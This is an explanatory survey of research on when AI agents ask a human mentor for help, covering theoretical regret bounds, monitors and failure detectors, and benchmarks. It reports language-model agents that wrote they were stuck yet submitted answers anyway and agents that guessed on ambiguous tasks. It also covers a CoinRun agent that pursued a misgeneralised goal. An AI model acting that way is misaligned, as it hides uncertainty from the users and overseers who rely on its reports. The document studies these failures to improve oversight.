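An agent should ask for help before it makes an irreversible error, and rarely at other times. A robot that calls its mentor only after breaking three parcels asks too late if its first trip destroys it. Avoiding such errors and asking rarely are each easy alone, because an agent that always asks is as safe as its mentor and one that never asks takes up nobody's time. To do both, the agent has to recognise a dangerous step before seeing the result.

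In Plaut, Zhu and Russell's mathematical model, the agent observes its situation at each step and either acts or asks. If it asks, it learns which action the mentor would take and takes that action. The payoff of an action is the chance of getting through the step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. These chances multiply, so small risks build up over a long run. The agent never observes its payoffs, because a real agent would see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely one was.

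Over a run of T steps, the agent's regret is

ln( mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout / agent's chance of doing so )

where the mentor faces the same situations as the agent. Most learning theory asks only that the average regret per step approach zero, and an agent could manage that while making one fatal mistake in a million steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore want the total regret to approach zero as T grows, along with the query rate. Total regret doesn't normally fall during a run, so this is a comparison between agents set up for runs of different lengths. An agent set up for a very long run must take less extra risk in total than one set up for a short run.

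### Why an agent that rarely asks can be almost certain to fail

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that no agent can reach both goals if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. If the query rate approaches zero as T grows, then in the worst case the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches zero too, even if the mentor never causes one. The proof constructs a world in which this happens:

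1. Each situation is a random point on a line from 0 to 1. Cut the line into f equal sections.
2. In each section, toss a coin to decide which of two actions is completely safe. The mentor always takes the safe one.
3. Make the other action harmless at the edges of the section and more dangerous towards the middle. If its risk grows at a rate L with distance from the nearest edge, it peaks at L/(2f) and averages L/(4f).
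4. A query in one section gives no information about any other. An agent that makes far fewer than f queries must guess in most sections, and about half its guesses are wrong.
5. The regret over the run is therefore about T/2 × L/(4f), or LT/(8f).

For this to work, f must be much larger than the number of queries, Q, or the agent could ask in every section. But f must also be much smaller than T, because the risk can't grow high in a narrow section. Plaut, Zhu and Russell set f at about √(QT).

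Suppose T is a million, Q is 100 and L is 1. The line then has 10,000 sections, and the agent has to guess in at least 9,900 of them. It takes the wrong action about 495,000 times, with an average risk of 0.000025 each time, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million.

The proof cuts the line into more sections as the run gets longer, so the agent always has more to learn than its queries can cover. If the number of sections stayed the same, an agent could ask in each one and then stop asking. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every agent that rarely asks will fail in every world.

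### Two assumptions that make rare queries enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell call their main assumption local generalization. Suppose the mentor would take action a in the present situation and took action b in an earlier one. Local generalization means that the payoffs of a and b in the present situation differ by at most

L × the distance between the two situations

For example, if a doctor ignored a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably almost as safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place. If L is 0.01 per millimetre, ignoring the larger spot adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

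The coin-toss world already satisfies this assumption, which is why the risk there had to grow gradually from the edge of each section. But it lets the mentor's policy be arbitrarily complicated. The positive result therefore also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

One measure of a policy class's simplicity is its VC dimension, the largest number of situations to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible pattern. The class of policies that ignore spots smaller than some cutoff and investigate the rest has a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff leads a doctor to investigate the smaller of two spots and ignore the larger. In the world with the coin tosses, the VC dimension is f, which grows without limit.

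If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must be somewhat spread out, so that an adversary can't keep choosing the exact point where the agent is unsure. This condition is unnecessary if the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, is also finite.

A simple policy class isn't enough without local generalization. Plaut, Zhu and Russell construct another world in which the mentor takes one action inside a single narrow interval and the other action everywhere else, and any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. If the interval could be in any of 10,000 places and the agent can make 100 queries over a million steps, the agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of finding the interval by asking, but about 100 of the million situations it faces will fall inside it.

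### The algorithm on a line

Suppose an agent reads X-rays and has to ignore or investigate each spot. Its mentor investigates spots of 6 mm or more, and the agent considers only policies with a single cutoff. It gives each of these candidates a weight and does the following at each step:

1. Draw a candidate policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and see which action it proposes.
2. Look through the stored cases in which the mentor took that same action, and find the nearest.
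3. If the nearest is further away than a set threshold, ask the mentor and store the answer. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

The agent also asks at random steps, whatever the distance, and uses the answers to reduce the weight of candidates that disagree with the mentor. Here is how it might handle six spots with a threshold of 1 mm, leaving out the random queries.

| Spot | Proposed action | Nearest stored case with that action | Result |
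|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 mm | Ignore | None | The agent asks, and the mentor ignores the spot |
| 3.6 mm | Ignore | 3.0 mm | The agent ignores the spot |
| 9.0 mm | Investigate | None | The agent asks, and the mentor investigates |
| 8.2 mm | Ignore | 3.0 mm | The agent asks, and the mentor investigates |
| 5.5 mm | Ignore | 3.0 mm | The agent asks, and the mentor ignores the spot |
| 6.2 mm | Ignore | 5.5 mm | The agent ignores the spot, which is a mistake |

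The 8.2 mm spot is close to the 9.0 mm spot, but the mentor investigated the 9.0 mm spot, so the similarity is no evidence that the 8.2 mm spot is safe to ignore. The 6.2 mm spot is within 1 mm of one that the mentor ignored, so the agent ignores it without asking, which is a mistake. With L at 0.01 per millimetre, that mistake adds at most 0.007 to the risk. If the agent later makes a random query about a similar spot, every candidate that would have ignored that spot loses weight.

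The random queries limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance rule limits the cost of each one. The total extra risk is at most

number of mistakes × L × threshold

Designers set the threshold and the rate of random queries according to the length of the run. For a line of length 1 with L = 1, the bounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, are as follows.

| Steps | Threshold | Random queries | Mistakes | Total regret |
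|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 10% of steps | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 trillion | 0.00000001 | 1% of steps | 10,000 | 0.0001 |

The longer run has more mistakes but less total regret, because each mistake adds much less regret. In the million-step run, the distance rule triggers about 10,000 queries and the random rule about 100,000, and most of these queries come when the agent would have been right anyway.

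The agent still assumes realizability for the mentor, meaning that one of its candidate policies matches the mentor's exactly or nearly so. If none does, the distance rule still limits the harm from each mistake, but the agent may make far more of them. With 500,000 mistakes in the million-step run, the bound on regret would be 50, which is too large to guarantee anything.

The algorithm is also slow, because it has to consider every candidate. With a VC dimension of 5, the million-step run could have up to about 10²⁸ candidates.

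### Earning reward when some steps are irreversible

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. Nobody resets the agent, and some of its steps are irreversible. In the paper's example, an agent without help can't tell which of two untried actions leads to "Heaven", where reward is high forever, and which leads to "Hell", where it is low forever.

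They also compare the agent with the mentor differently. Both start in the same situation, and each then faces the results of its own choices. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret includes almost all the reward it could have had. An agent already in Hell would still satisfy Cohen and Hutter's performance theorem, since the mentor could do no better from there.

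The proof has three reductions, each turning a guarantee for one learning problem into a guarantee for a harder one. Suppose a run lasts 100 million steps, situations lie on a line of length 1, and L is 1. Suppose also that some learner makes at most 5 mistakes predicting the mentor's actions if it sees the right answer after every step.

1. Let the agent see the answer only when it asks, and have it ask at random on 1 per cent of steps. It trains the learner on those steps alone, where the learner makes at most 5 mistakes. Over the whole run, the agent therefore makes at most 500 on average.
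2. Add the distance rule with a threshold of 0.0001. Each mistake now adds at most 0.0001 to the risk of catastrophe, or 0.05 for all 500.
3. Use the same agent, unchanged, to earn reward. It loses at most about 0.05 per step compared with the mentor, or about 5 million out of a possible 100 million.

The last reduction works because the agent never observes its payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The limit of 0.05 therefore applies to every kind of danger that satisfies local generalization, including the danger of reaching worse situations than the mentor would have. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues add the loss from reaching worse situations to the much smaller loss from choosing worse actions in the situations the agent does reach.

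Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019) also has a regret bound for irreversible environments, but it assumes finitely many states and hypotheses. The new result allows infinitely many states, as long as the agent can measure the distances between them.

The guarantee gets much weaker as the number of dimensions, n, increases. A dimension here is one of the numbers that describe a situation, such as the size or density of a spot. The bounds on the query rate and the average regret per step both shrink in proportion to

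T^(−1/(2n+2))

apart from logarithms. The table shows what this means for queries if the constants are ignored.

| Dimensions | Query rate over a million steps | Steps needed for a 1% query rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

The agent needs a stored case near every situation it handles alone. If cases are 0.1 apart, it takes about 10 to cover a line of length 1, 100 to cover a square and 10 billion to cover a ten-dimensional cube. Irreversibility doesn't cause this growth, because Ortner and Ryabko proved a bound with the same exponent in 2012 for environments where agents can recover from any error. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues suggest starting the agent with a set of records so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with queries.

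### Asking where all the models agree

The delivery robot took the side path without asking because all its models overrated that route. With the distance rule, the robot would look for a past query in which the mentor took the side path, find none, and ask for help, whatever its models predicted. The rule can therefore make an agent ask about a danger that all its models omit.

The rule doesn't help the robot discover that the back lane is better than the road, because a query shows only which route the mentor would take.

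The agent's safety also depends on the mentor's. A mentor with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe at each step would almost certainly cause one within 10,000 steps, and so would an agent that performed as well as the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that if no mentor is almost always safe at a task, perhaps nobody should use AI for it.

### When a hazard looks familiar

The distance rule replaces an assumption about world models with one about similarity, which can also be wrong. In the earlier example, the mentor stays in when the river is high. If the robot's measure of distance includes the river's height, a day with high water is far from every stored trip, so the robot asks for help. But if the measure includes only the parcel's weight and the time of day, the distance between that day and an ordinary one can be zero, and the robot sets out. Local generalization is then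 false for every value of L, because the two days differ in risk.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell discuss the same problem with the X-rays. If the risk jumps for any spot over 3 mm, a measure based on size alone wrongly treats 3.0 and 3.1 mm as similar. A better measure would place them far apart. Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out that the agent needs only the distance to the nearest stored case, not a full description of each situation, and argue that the distance is easier to get. But a measure that places 3.0 and 3.1 mm far apart must already incorporate knowledge that something important changes between them.

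Many methods exist for detecting inputs unlike the training data, a task called out-of-distribution detection. Plaut, Zhu and Russell leave open whether the standard methods measure a distance that satisfies local generalization. There is some evidence that many do not. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a detector would flag pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. The detector measures the distance between images using the features the classifier has learned. Given one picture of a dog and one of an aeroplane, cat or truck, it rated the dog as less familiar only 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The classifier had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned the features that separate them.

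Removing irrelevant features can help detect unfamiliar inputs, but only if the designer knows what kind to expect. On larger classifiers, Li, Lu and colleagues kept only the features that best separated a given set of unfamiliar images from the training data, which raised the detector's score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one classifier, the features that worked best for one set made detection worse on others. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also reports that distance-based methods easily detect images far from the training data but often give unfamiliar images near that data scores similar to those of familiar images.

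These experiments used image classifiers, not agents with mentors, and a designer could measure distance in some other way. But an agent that learned its measure of similarity from its mentor's past choices could have the same gap. If the shape of a spot never affected those choices, nothing would train the agent to represent shape, and it might not notice the first spot whose shape signaled danger.

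A measure of distance can also be too sensitive. If a hospital replaced its scanner and every image came out slightly brighter, the agent might ask about all of them, although nothing relevant to the patients had changed.

The table compares the distance rule with the triggers in the pessimistic agent and in the imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda.

| Trigger | When the agent asks | What it detects | What it misses | What it assumes |
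|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value gap | It expects the mentor to earn more than its own worst case, or its worst case is zero | A mentor who may do better, or a choice where every option might be disastrous | Dangers that all the kept world models omit | The true world and the mentor's true policy are among its models |
| Model disagreement | The kept models of the mentor predict different choices | Doubt about what the mentor would do | Situations where all the kept models are wrong in the same way | The mentor's true policy is among its models |
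| Distance | The mentor has not taken the proposed action in any stored case that is close enough | Unfamiliar situations, even where all the models agree | Dangers that the measure of distance leaves out | Similar situations have similar risks, and the mentor's policy is in a known, learnable class |

An agent could ask for help whenever any of the three triggers fired. It would ask more often and miss fewer dangers, but it could still drive onto a bridge that had cracked overnight. If the bridge looked the same as the day before and no model included the crack, the agent would have no reason to ask.

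## Do neural agents ask for help in time?

Proofs about when an agent will ask for help depend on assumptions that are hard to check for a trained neural network, so researchers can change the agent's surroundings after training and record when it asks. A query is late if it comes after the mistake it should have prevented, missed if it never comes, and needless if the agent would have managed alone. An agent that asks more readily usually misses fewer queries but makes more needless ones, so a fair comparison between agents holds the query rate fixed or penalizes each query.

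### Asking after the coin has gone by

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent had learned to run right, and it ignored the coin on the way. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent pursues a goal that matched the true one only in training.

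A second agent, trained on the new levels, served as the mentor. Each time the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose the first agent's next action. Trinh and colleagues ran every trigger on 1,000 levels and compared the triggers at equal query rates.

Five of the triggers used the agent's confidence in its own actions. One made the agent ask for help whenever the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. When the threshold was set so that 20 per cent of training steps fell below it, the agent also asked on close to 20 per cent of steps in the new levels, so overall it was about as confident there as in training.

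All five did about equally well, and better than never asking. But the agent asked most often at the right-hand wall, where the coin used to be, and rarely when it met the coin. Most of these queries were late. Trinh and colleagues learned this by inspecting the runs and give no count of queries before and after the coin.

They also tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that fits a tight sphere around the training observations and flags anything far from its centre.

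| Trigger | When the agent asked | Performance at equal query rates |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence (five versions) | Mostly at the right-hand wall | Better than never asking |
| Anomaly detector on the game's images | – | Barely better than low confidence |
| Anomaly detector on the agent's internal representation | Throughout the level, with no link to the coin | Better than low confidence, about the same as random |
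| Random steps | Throughout the level | Clearly better than low confidence |

The paper's abstract concludes that triggers based on the agent's internal state request help only after a mistake. This fits the confidence triggers, but the anomaly detector on the internal representation sent queries at all stages of the level. Its problem was that its queries were unrelated to the coin. Random queries probably did well because many came early, when the mentor could still steer the agent to the right spot.

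To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two networks on the new levels to decide when to ask for help. Both did far better than any trigger, and better than the mentor playing alone. The first network received the game's images, and asked on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the agent's internal representation, and asked on 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin and 13.4 per cent without it. This second network had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay.

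Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal representation leaves out the coin. During training, running right was always enough to earn the reward, so the network did not need to represent the coin separately.

### Nineteen environments and no reliable trigger

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger test, YRC-Bench, and compares 23 methods in 19 environments (three grid mazes, eleven video games and five robot-arm tasks). In each environment, the agent trains on one version and then faces a different one, where it can hand control to an expert it has never worked with. Its score is the reward it earns minus a penalty for every step the expert controls, combined over a range of penalty sizes. At the highest penalty, an agent that hands over the whole task scores about zero.

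The designers need to set the threshold for asking for help before the agent meets the expert. Danesh and colleagues choose it by simulating the test on the training tasks, with a half-trained copy standing in for the agent and the fully trained agent standing in for the expert. This worked fairly well, since choosing the threshold under the real test conditions improved the scores only slightly in most environments.

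No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random beat more elaborate triggers in several of them. Confidence triggers did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments, the opposite of the result in CoinRun.

The benchmark also has an oracle, a network that learns when to ask by practising in the test environment with the expert. Ordinary triggers came close to it in two mazes and a climbing game but did much worse on the robot-arm tasks. On the box-packing task, the weakest version of the oracle scored 0.83, which is 13.7 per cent higher than the best ordinary trigger's 0.73. On the other four tasks, the oracle was ahead by at least 21 to 40 per cent, depending on the task.

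Danesh and colleagues blame the simplicity of the triggers, most of which compare a single number with a threshold. Replacing them with the oracle's learned policies raised scores substantially in 10 environments. But those policies had also been trained under the test conditions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from a richer policy and how much from better data.

### Robots that predict their own failures

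A robot can also have a monitor that raises an alarm when it detects signs of failure. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) built one for π0.5, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The monitor uses the network's internal activity to estimate how much of the task remains, and raises an alarm if the robot falls too far behind the pace of successful runs. It learns only from successful runs, whereas two versions of an older monitor, SAFE, also learn from failed ones.

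The researchers tested the monitors on 600 simulated runs, half of which failed. The table shows the share of failures each monitor had caught by different points in the run, with false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs.

| Monitor | A quarter | Half | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE-MLP | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |

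Even the best monitor missed 23 per cent of failures, and none had caught more than 37 per cent by halfway through the run. Times are measured from the start of the run, so an alarm at the halfway point is still useful if the robot drops the cup later. But a robot usually falls behind schedule only after something has started to go wrong.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed to warn of failure earlier. It uses the current camera image and the robot's next movement to predict a compressed version of the next view, then scores that prediction for signs of failure. It also checks the current view. Averaged over four sets of simulated tasks, its balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it did not flag) was 80 per cent. In failed runs, its first alarm came on average 41 per cent of the way through, counting a missed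 failure as 100 per cent.

Other monitors tended to be accurate or early, but not both. With one robot policy, a monitor called FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 81 per cent, but on average it raised its alarm 81 per cent of the way through the run. With the same policy, ReAP had a balanced accuracy of 77 per cent and raised its alarm, on average, 33 per cent of the way through. With another policy, Diff-DAgger raised its alarm 16 per cent of the way through, but its accuracy was 53 per cent, hardly better than guessing.

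ReAP seems to use the proposed movement. When Liu and colleagues gave its predictor a movement from a different run, a combined score for accuracy and timeliness fell from 0.683 to 0.618. They also tested it on a real robot, where its balanced accuracy was again about 80 per cent. However, the alarms didn't change what the robot did, so we can't tell from this test whether they came early enough for anyone to prevent the failure.

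Some monitors check only whether a robot's successive plans agree, so a robot that sticks to a failing plan passes. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore pairs this check with a vision-language model that judges from video whether the task is progressing. In tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the consistency check alone scored a failed run higher than a successful one only 48 per cent of the time.

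### Language-model agents that guess

Agents that write software can usually ask their user a question, but they often guess instead. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed facts, made requests ambiguous or added contradictions, so that no agent could reliably complete them without help. Each task has three to five such gaps. The agent can ask a simulated person questions, and the person supplies a missing fact only if asked about it.

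The table shows the results for database tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Gaps never resolved by asking | Questions off target | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 45% | 86% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 46% | 86% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 64% | 89% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 46% | 91% | 39% |

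On programming tasks, no model resolved more than 37 per cent of the gaps. The developers of all four models have since released newer ones, so these figures reflect the state of the art in early 2026. An off-target question isn't always needless, since the agent may have noticed a real gap and asked about it badly.

Agents don't always ask for help when they notice a problem. In 45 per cent of the Opus 4.6 failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

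*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) measured when agents ask for help, using 100 sessions per model on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, and its first question came 43 per cent of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

A question is late if the agent has already acted on a guess and can't undo the action. A question halfway through a task can still be in time, because some gaps appear only once work has begun. When Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues prevented Opus 4.6 from looking at the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61 to 11 per cent.

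An agent's failure to ask for help can also go unnoticed when it guesses right. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that select items on websites using first-person images and a spoken or written request. Reviewers examined 44 successful runs by two models, Terra and Gemini. In 38 of them, the agent chose an item while the request still had at least two plausible meanings that called for different choices. The agent had received a clarifying answer before choosing in only two of the 44 runs.

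### Does ensemble disagreement track a model's errors?

An agent could also use ensemble disagreement, the signal that MOReL relies on, to decide when to ask. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested how well disagreement matches the ensemble's actual error. They trained ensembles on records of one policy's behaviour and measured the ensembles' errors on records of other policies with the same simulated robot. They then calculated the rank correlation between disagreement and error, which is 1 if both put the steps in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

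| Measure | Cheetah, other policies' records | Cheetah, exploiting policies | One-legged robot, other policies' records | One-legged robot, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| MOReL's largest difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| MOPO's largest predicted deviation | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Lu and colleagues ran a harder test with policies that exploit the models' errors. They trained policies inside the models with no penalty, picked those whose returns the models overestimated most, and replayed their steps in the true simulator. For the cheetah, all three measures became less reliable on the steps where a warning matters most.

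Ensemble disagreement was usually higher on steps with rare, large errors, but it would still cause many needless queries. A step with one of the largest 1 per cent of errors had a higher ensemble standard deviation than an ordinary step 93 per cent of the time. But average precision was only 0.25, so about three in four alarms would have been false, averaged over possible thresholds. Adding models to the ensemble helped in some settings and hurt in others.

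Disagreement was better at detecting error than distance from the data. Lu and colleagues see this as a benefit, because a model can be accurate about a situation far from its data, and the agent can then take advantage of this.

These tests changed the robot's behaviour but not the physics. Khan and Šiljak (2026) changed the physics in *Nothing to Disagree About*. They trained three models to predict what happens when a simulated arm pushes a T-shaped block, using image features from a fixed vision network. Under normal conditions, the rank correlation between the models' disagreement and the error in the block's predicted position was 0.56 one step ahead, but only 0.22 by the fifteenth step of a predicted run.

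They then changed the conditions partway through 200 runs and compared each with an identical run without the change.

| Change | Error in the block's predicted position | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 times as large | 0.77 times as large |
| More friction | 1.45 times | 1.07 times |
| Sudden shove, at that step | 11.2 times | 1.00 times |
| Different lighting, same physics | – | 1.13 times |

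The models couldn't react at the moment of the shove because they hadn't yet received an image of it. Two steps later they had, and their disagreement fell to 0.74 times its normal level. An alarm set to go off in 5 per cent of unchanged runs went off in only 2 per cent of runs with a slippery floor. An agent that asked for help when this alarm went off would ask more often when someone switched on a lamp, but less often just as its predictions became worse.

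Comparing each prediction with the next real image worked better. The difference between the two doubled on the slippery floor. But the robot can measure it only after acting, so this method can't prevent a fatal first step.

Other recent results are mixed. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found a rank correlation of 0.678 between disagreement and error when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027 when they were random. *Biased Dreams* (2026) reports that in one family of recurrent world models, disagreement stops tracking the error that builds up over a long imagined run, and the models overestimate reward. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a robot model. About half of the relationship between disagreement and error came from within single runs, so disagreement tracked changes in error during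 a run as well as marking some runs as difficult.

Khan and Šiljak don't claim that MOPO or MOReL fail in the same way, since those methods were designed for robots whose positions and speeds are given directly as numbers.

### Why models trained on the same data can share an error

Each model's prediction can be written as

prediction = truth + shared error + the model's own error

Disagreement between models depends only on the errors they don't share, because subtracting one prediction from another cancels both the truth and the shared error. Suppose three models ignore how slippery the floor is and predict that a block will slide 9, 10 and 11 centimetres. Their average is exactly right on a normal floor, where the block slides 10 centimetres, but 20 centimetres too low on a slippery floor, where it slides 30. The models make the same predictions on both floors, so they disagree by the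 same amount.

Khan and Šiljak traced the shared error to the fact that all their models ignored motion. Each model received three successive images, enough to show how the block was moving. When they replaced the two earlier images with copies of the latest one, removing all signs of motion, the models' one-step errors on the slippery floor changed by less than 3 per cent. A fully trained model released by other researchers also ignored the motion.

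The models barely needed it to predict the training data. Friction never varied, and the block moved only while the arm was pushing it, so the latest image and the arm's action were nearly enough to predict the next image. The three models started from different random weights but learned the same shortcut. Khan and Šiljak expect that a more varied ensemble would also fail unless its members took account of how objects respond, but they haven't tested this. Their own ensemble was small, briefly trained and limited to one task.

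More data of the same kind could make disagreement between the models a less reliable warning. Each model's own error would shrink while the shared error remained, so their predictions would move closer to the same wrong answer.

### Which errors has more training reduced?

The clearest evidence on missed alarms comes from Robometer, a large model that estimates a robot's progress from video. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested it before and after further training on successful and failed runs of the robot's tasks. With false alarms held at 5 per cent, the share of failures it detected rose from 33 to 72 per cent. The share detected by halfway through the run rose from 8 to 34 per cent, so alarms also came earlier. These figures don't show whether more alarms came before the mistake itself.

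Training can reduce both missed and needless questions. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open language model, on 120 tasks. They rewarded each question about a real gap, gave a smaller penalty for each irrelevant or repeated question, and added a final reward for the share of gaps found. On 30 new tasks of the same type, the trained model resolved more gaps, and a larger share of its questions addressed real gaps. Training on either database or programming tasks also improved its questions on the other type. The reward didn't depend on how early the model asked a question, so these results don't show whether training reduces late questions.

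Some monitors do much worse on tasks that weren't in their training data. One that learns only what successful runs look like could pick out the failed run from a pair of one failed and one successful run 90 per cent of the time on tasks it had trained on, but only 63 per cent of the time on other tasks. The progress probe did about equally well on both, at 91 and 90 per cent.

These improvements came from records of failures, feedback on questions, or experience with the relevant tasks. An agent that stays with familiar actions collects little of this data by itself. In CoinRun, the networks that asked at useful moments had practised on the new levels with the mentor. More training on levels with the coin at the far right would still have given the original agent no reason to distinguish the coin from the wall.

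## Can a cautious agent test its model safely?

An agent can learn what an untried action does by trying it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, worked out the consequences of exploring this way without ever ruling out a possibility. They study asymptotically optimal agents. In every environment with computable probabilities, the value of such an agent's policy eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable from the situation the agent is in at that time.

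Cohen, Catt and Hutter's theorem applies to any event E, assuming that the true environment offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever. With probability one, E then either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning the agent no longer gets recurring, recognisable chances to cause it. If E is the agent's own destruction, the agent either dies or loses the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation because a capable agent would have to lose many other abilities too, just as a person who can't step in front of a lorry can't cross a road.

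The proof shows that such an agent must keep trying everything:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action nine times and then stops, although the opportunity keeps coming up.
2. Imagine a false environment that is identical to the true one until the tenth attempt, after which every reward is the maximum.
3. The agent never makes a tenth attempt, so the two environments give it the same data and it behaves the same way in both.
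4. In the false environment, it keeps turning down maximum reward forever and settling for less. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there.
5. The same argument works for any number of attempts, so an asymptotically optimal agent can never stop. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving a thousand attempts is about one in 23,000.

In the false environment, reward after an event is perfect, whereas in μ_E every reward after the event is zero. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids the event because it has not ruled out μ_E, while the asymptotically optimal agent is drawn towards it by the possibility of perfect reward, which it has not ruled out either.

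In the "Heaven or Hell" problem of Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, one untried action leads to Heaven and another to Hell, and the agent can't tell which is which. Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 0.9 per step and Hell gives 0, and add a third option, waiting, which gives 0.5. An agent that waits forever misses 0.4 per step, so an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually try one of the two actions. Its data up to that point are the same whichever action leads to Hell. If it picks the first action with probability p, it goes to Hell with probability p in one of the two possible worlds and 1 − p in the other, so the risk is at least 50 per cent in at least one of them. An agent that ends up in Hell still counts as asymptotically optimal.

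The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will happen, and it doesn't apply to agents that are willing to stop exploring. Like the Bayesian agent in the two-armed bandit, an agent that maximises its expected reward explores only while the likely gain outweighs the likely loss. Cohen, Catt and Hutter give an example with a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it will always give 0. At the first step, trying the second action is worth about 0.59, so the agent should explore. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, another try is worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider this reasonable, although the agent will never find out if the action starts giving 1 at step 1,000.

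### Let the mentor try it

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) has the mentor take the informative actions. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes both how the world responds to actions and how the mentor behaves. The agent then does the following:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs, and plan to follow the best policy under that hypothesis for a set number of steps.
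2. Before each action, check whether every remaining hypothesis gives the mentor some chance of taking it in the present state. If so, take it. Otherwise, defer.
3. Update its beliefs on the results and on the mentor's choices, and discard any hypothesis that becomes too improbable.

The mentor must never enter a trap, meaning a state that permanently lowers the reward the agent can achieve, and in every state must take an optimal action with a probability above some minimum, ε. Because of the first condition, the check in step 2 keeps the agent safe as long as the true hypothesis remains on the list. The second condition lets the agent surpass its mentor. For example, a mentor who takes the best action 1 per cent of the time and otherwise takes harmless but useless ones will earn little reward, but the agent can learn to take the best action nearly every time.

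The second condition also turns the mentor's avoidance of an action into evidence, so the agent can test a hypothesis about an action without anyone taking it. Suppose the agent has two equally likely hypotheses about action B. In one, B is a trap and the mentor never takes it. In the other, B is the best action and the mentor takes it 1 per cent of the time. When the agent draws the second hypothesis, it would take B, but B fails the check, so the agent defers to the mentor. If the mentor takes B, the agent can rule out the trap. Each time the mentor takes A instead, the odds in favour of B fall by 1 per cent, and after about 460 such choices they are down to 1 to 100.

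However, a mentor may avoid B only because they wrongly believe it pays 0.3. This mentor breaks the second condition, and the agent becomes nearly certain that B is a trap.

Kosoy measures regret against the best policy for the true environment, on a scale where the largest possible regret is 1. With a discount factor of γ, the regret is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of times the agent defers grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). An agent that looks about 10,000 steps ahead has a γ of 0.9999, which makes these two factors 0.1 and 10. For 100 million steps, they are 0.01 and 100. But with 100 hypotheses, the regret bound includes a further factor of more than 1,000, so unless the theorem's unspecified constant is small, the bound guarantees nothing until the agent looks about a trillion steps ahead.

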